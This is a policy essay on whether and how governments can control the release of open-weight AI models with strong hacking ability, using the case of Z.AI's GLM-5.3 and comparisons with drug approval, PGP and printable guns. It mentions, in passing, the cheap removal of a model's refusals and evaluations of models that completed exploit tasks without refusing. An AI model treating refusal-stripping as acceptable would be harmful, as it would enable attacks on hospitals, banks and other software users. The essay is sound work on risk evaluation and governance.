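Two weeks was long enough to measure GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Japan's institute tested the model on all 41 flaws for about $680, using 74 hours of running time. At the same rate, Anthropic's 410 attempts would have cost about $6,800, and Z.AI could have finished them in a few days by running many at once. Z.AI's partners could also have tried the simple techniques that Anthropic used against the safeguards. Before publishing the weights, Z.AI could have known most of what outsiders reported in September.

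But a short test leaves little time to correct mistakes. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for grading. After the institute changed three settings in its testing software, the score rose to 8.34. A regulator relying on the first run would have thought GLM-5.3 much less dangerous than GLM-5.2. The strange result gave the institute reason to check, but it might have missed an error that cut the score by only a third.

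Two weeks of hosted use could also show how subscribers tried to misuse the model. But this evidence is biased, because criminals who knew the weights would soon be public had good reason to wait for a copy that nobody could monitor.

The delay was far too short for most repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they make it public. Z.AI's partners had found more than 2,400 flaws. Some makers may have heard about theirs before August, but many users would still have had to install the repairs. The testers also could not learn in two weeks what people would do with GLM-5.3 once they had better tools or had trained it further, as Z.AI had done with GLM-5.2.

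### A result that should have stopped the release

Z.AI should have decided before testing which result would make it postpone publication. Otherwise, the company could explain away almost any score, especially after announcing a publication date. It should have applied this condition to the model with its refusals removed, because attackers would use that version.

For example, Z.AI could have decided to give the makers of affected software 90 days to fix it before publishing the model if such a copy completed attacks that no earlier open model could. Kimi K3 had never run code of its own choosing on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 did so on seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test, with one attempt at each. This rule would have delayed publication from late August to at least mid-November. Better refusals could not have changed the result, so the safety work Z.AI planned for the two weeks could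 have made little difference to whether publishing was wise.

One argument against such a rule, published in Lawfare, is that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on stronger defenses. Defenses take time to build, so this is also a reason to publish later. A better objection is that another developer might have published an equally capable model during the delay, as the Brown researchers did with GPT-2. That does not seem to have happened quickly, since GLM-5.3 was still the best open model when Barry ranked models by hacking ability in October. Waiting until then would probably have kept this level of ability from the public for several more weeks.

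A longer delay would have hurt defenders who needed their own copy. Z.AI could have given the weights to a few vetted firms, at some risk of a leak like LLaMA's. Other defenders could have kept using the hosted model and OpenVuln.

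## Whether one country's approval rule can govern copies everywhere

Z.AI is a Chinese company, so neither the United States nor the European Union could easily have made it wait 90 days before publishing GLM-5.3. Drug regulators have less trouble with foreign products. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug made in India, customs officers can stop shipments at the border and pharmacies cannot legally sell it. Smugglers will still bring some in, but they have to get past the border repeatedly because every patient needs new pills.

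Once one person in a country has downloaded a model's weights, they can make copies for everyone else. Blocking 90 percent of download attempts therefore may not cut the supply by 90 percent, the way stopping 90 percent of smuggled pills would. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download it in under two hours.

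Blocking a model within a country also does little to protect that country's hospitals and banks, because attackers can work from abroad. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek. A South Korean approval rule could have kept that model out of Korean companies but could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing it in China.

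### An encryption program and a printable gun

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypts email. It fell under the export rules that Daniel Bernstein later challenged, but people put it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the law. By the time they closed the case without charges in January 1996, people around the world were using the program.

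PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. The controls covered software but not printed books, so the supporters published the source code as books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

The same controls had much more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered strong encryption to Americans but shipped a weaker version abroad. In August 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted with the weaker version. For several years, the controls kept strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, who used whatever came with their browser, but not from anyone willing to look for PGP. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

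In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down while it considered whether posting them was an unlicensed export. The group complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies, and the files have been available ever since.

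Anyone who wanted to fire a Liberator still needed a printer and ammunition, and governments can restrict ammunition. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so governments had nothing similar to restrict. The most capable AI models are closer to the gun in this respect, because they need expensive computers that most people have to rent.

### The American rules

The United States came close to proposing an approval rule in 2026 and then ruled one out. Kevin Hassett spoke of models being "proven safe" like drugs on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Less than four weeks later, President Trump signed the June executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order's section on advanced models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance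 for developing, publishing or distributing them.

The order instead set up classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the tests measure only hacking, the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not by itself make a model covered.

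Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but creates much of what one would need, because the government will have a way to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Congress could later make the test compulsory, but it would still have to decide how to treat open models and foreign developers.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials completed the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework reportedly does. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the framework would focus on the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight ones. Foreign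 developers would have little reason to volunteer in any case.

Stan reports that the government previewed the secret rules for selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the government to publish them. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. An American company that wants to publish a model therefore cannot easily check whether the government would consider the model dangerous.

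The government can still use export controls, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's hosted models in June, but those controls generally don't cover weights that are already public.

### What the European Union can order

The European Union has binding rules for advanced models but does not require developers to wait for approval. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from other duties, but the law firm Freshfields notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

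These duties fall on the provider, and people who modify a model rarely become one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training cost $90 million, a company could spend almost $30 million on further training at the same prices without becoming a provider. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if nobody knows how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

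Because the threshold is high, a hospital that adapts a model to its own records doesn't take on an AI developer's duties. But someone who removes a model's refusals, which can cost less than $200, also avoids those duties. The person who makes the most dangerous version may therefore have no duties as a provider, while the original developer remains bound by them without controlling that version. Lowering the threshold would burden the hospital without helping much, since a criminal could post a modified model anonymously.

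Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, *Article 93* lets it ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

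A recall of a hosted model could work about as well as the American suspension did in June. For downloaded weights, the provider could stop new downloads and ask companies to delete their copies, and many would probably agree, but nobody can prove they have not kept a copy. A European recall of an open model would therefore mainly prevent new, law-abiding users from getting it.

The fine may not deter a foreign developer much either. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. That is a lot compared with its revenue, but investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. Z.AI might worry more about losing European customers.

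A developer may also be able to avoid the role of provider. Freshfields gives the example of a company outside the EU that builds a model into a product and sells the product in Europe. The model's developer is normally the provider, but the seller takes on that role if the developer has clearly excluded such use. A European regulator could then act against the seller, which may not know enough about the model to test it properly. Such exclusions do not stop copying. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's license banned military use, yet people allegedly used its models for the Chinese military.

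### California and China

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how the law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Such laws can reveal that a developer tested badly, which may embarrass it into doing better, but they do not let the state block a release.

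SB 53 also applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects startups from paperwork, but Z.AI earned only about a fifth of that amount in 2025. A developer can publish a model that is nearly as good at hacking as one that Anthropic withheld and still be too small for the strictest part of the law to apply.

China has the most direct power over the leading open models, because Chinese companies make them. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model.

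In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

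Like the American exemption for public technology, this one means the controls can only work before a developer publishes a model. If the final rules require a company to get a license before it first publishes a restricted model, China will have something close to approval regulation for open weights. But officials might use it mainly to keep valuable technology at home, and a test for commercial or military value would not necessarily stop the models most dangerous to foreign hospitals.

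### A test finished 22 days after the release

The American government has good tests for foreign open models, but it can usually run them only after release. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July. On 27 July, Moonshot released the weights of the more capable Kimi K3.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without needing Z.AI's help. The model scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an attack.

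The results were useful to defenders, but CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so it did not test the worst case. The results also could not affect the decision to publish.

The timing suggests that testing before release is feasible. CAISI's test took 22 days, and the June order allows up to 30. If Z.AI had shared the weights privately in mid-May, CAISI could have finished before anyone else had them. But the United States had no power to make a Chinese company wait.

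CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. At the rate Hugging Face later recorded for GLM-5.3, people would download a model about 41,000 times in 72 hours, compared with about 300,000 times in 22 days. Faster testing would warn defenders and hosting sites earlier, but still too late to contain the model. Testing faster would also leave less time to catch mistakes like the Japanese institute's faulty first run with GLM-5.3.

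### Developers and hosting sites

Developers are the best point of control, because before publication they hold the only authorized copies. But a government can reliably control only the developers within its reach. The United States has put Z.AI, under its earlier name Zhipu, on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. The listing can make it harder for Z.AI to get chips, but it did not stop the company from publishing GLM-5.3 or Americans from downloading it.

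An American approval rule limited to American developers would not have stopped the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The rule would matter much more if an American company were about to publish a model better than any Chinese open model. Refusing approval could then delay access to the new model's added abilities everywhere until a foreign developer caught up.

The United States has some control over foreign releases through hosting sites. Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could require it to refuse a dangerous model wherever the developer is based. Current law is unclear. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, argues that Congress should extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, but it does not specify how much checking hosting sites should have to do.

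If Hugging Face removed a model and its modified versions, people without much skill or patience might give up. Others could use a Chinese site such as ModelScope or get the files from one another, as people did when LLaMA leaked. Hugging Face would also struggle to recognize every copy. The House committee points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

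### Cloud companies

Cloud companies can control access to the hardware needed to run a large model. Just holding the 750 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 in memory takes at least six Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A suitable server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who want to use the full model have to rent one or pay a company that already runs it.

A company that runs the model for its customers can screen their requests and close accounts. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department set out good testing practices for these companies. A company that only rents out computers has less control because it does not normally see what its customers do on them. It could check customers' identities, but inspecting the machines they rent would expose private data, and hospitals and banks often run their own copies to protect that data.

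Compression also lets more people run a model without a cloud company. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink GLM-5.3 to about 380 gigabytes and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash to 160. The compressed Flash model would fit in the memory of an expensive desktop computer, though it might run slowly and make more mistakes. As computers improve, cloud companies will control less of any given model's use. Foreign cloud companies, and criminals who hijack other people's servers, are already outside an American rule.

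### Large commercial users

Governments can most easily control their own departments and the companies that sell to them. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The House report, which this committee helped write, recommends broader limits, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). It also recommends that companies keep an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside their products.

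Such a list would help even if nobody banned anything. If CAISI found that a model leaked passwords, a company could check whether it was using the model and replace it. Without the list, the company might not know it was using the model, because a supplier could have built it into a chatbot under another name.

These rules work like the controls on Netscape's browser. They can change what law-abiding companies use, which reduces accidents and makes a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but they have almost no effect on criminals. They can make a country less safe if they take a cheap defensive tool away from a hospital that has no good substitute. A ban based on a developer's location also misses dangerous models from elsewhere and excludes harmless ones from the banned location.

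Combining these controls would do more than any one of them. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a published model for crime. If hosting sites stop half of them and cloud companies stop 60 percent of the rest, 200 remain. Stopping the other 80 percent could prevent many small attacks. But the 200 would probably include the most capable groups, which know where to find a copy and how to get computers without showing identification. If those groups do most of the damage, the controls might prevent much less than 80 percent of the harm.

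### What an international agreement would add

An agreement between countries could restore control at the developer, before anyone has a copy. Suppose companies in five countries can each build an equally dangerous model, and each country's regulator has a 90 percent chance of blocking its release. If the regulators decide independently, the chance that all five block release is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. The most permissive country would in effect decide for everyone. A shared threshold could raise that chance considerably by leading the regulators to the same decision.

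The agreement could start with just the United States and China. They have most of the leading developers, so a shared rule would cover nearly all the open models that have set records for hacking in 2026. Other countries could join later, as their companies caught up.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check for public releases of model weights because, unlike a secret weapons program, they are visible to everyone. Inspectors would have more trouble with leaks, since a government could let a model escape and blame a thief. They also could not see private transfers to a friendly government or a criminal group.

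Getting both governments to agree would be hard. The House report accuses China of using open models to make other countries depend on its technology, and calls for the United States to compete by building its own. Each government would have to give up an advantage and would worry that the other was using safety as an excuse. According to Özcan and colleagues, governments had no common standard for open releases in July 2025, and that year's Paris summit produced a declaration in favor of open-source AI without dealing with the risks of the most advanced models.

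A weaker agreement might be easier to reach and still help. For example, developers could promise to give several countries' institutes 30 days with a model before publishing it. The institutes could test it together and warn the makers of vulnerable software. No government would have to accept another's veto, but South Korean banks would have a month to prepare for a model made in China.

### How to tell whether a national rule works

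A national rule could block a release at home and still fail to reduce harm. If an American regulator refused to let a company publish a model, the benefit would depend mainly on how long the rest of the world then went without an equally capable open one. If a foreign developer published one 30 days later, the refusal would have delayed access by at most 30 days. If that took nine months, defenders would have had time to make many repairs. Researchers could record this delay for each refusal, using the same tests to compare the two models.

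Researchers could test controls on copies directly by having hosting sites and cloud companies agree to block a harmless model. They could then ask 50 people with ordinary computer skills to get a working copy within a day, with a budget of $500, and ask a few experts to do the same. If 45 of the ordinary users succeeded, the controls would be nearly useless. If only five did, the controls would offer some protection against amateurs, even if all the experts succeeded.

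The best evidence would come from investigators' records of real attacks. If these records showed how attackers had obtained their models, a regulator could see whether attackers gave up on a blocked model, switched to another or found a copy elsewhere. Comparing the number of attacks in countries with and without a rule would be much less informative, because an attacker in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third.
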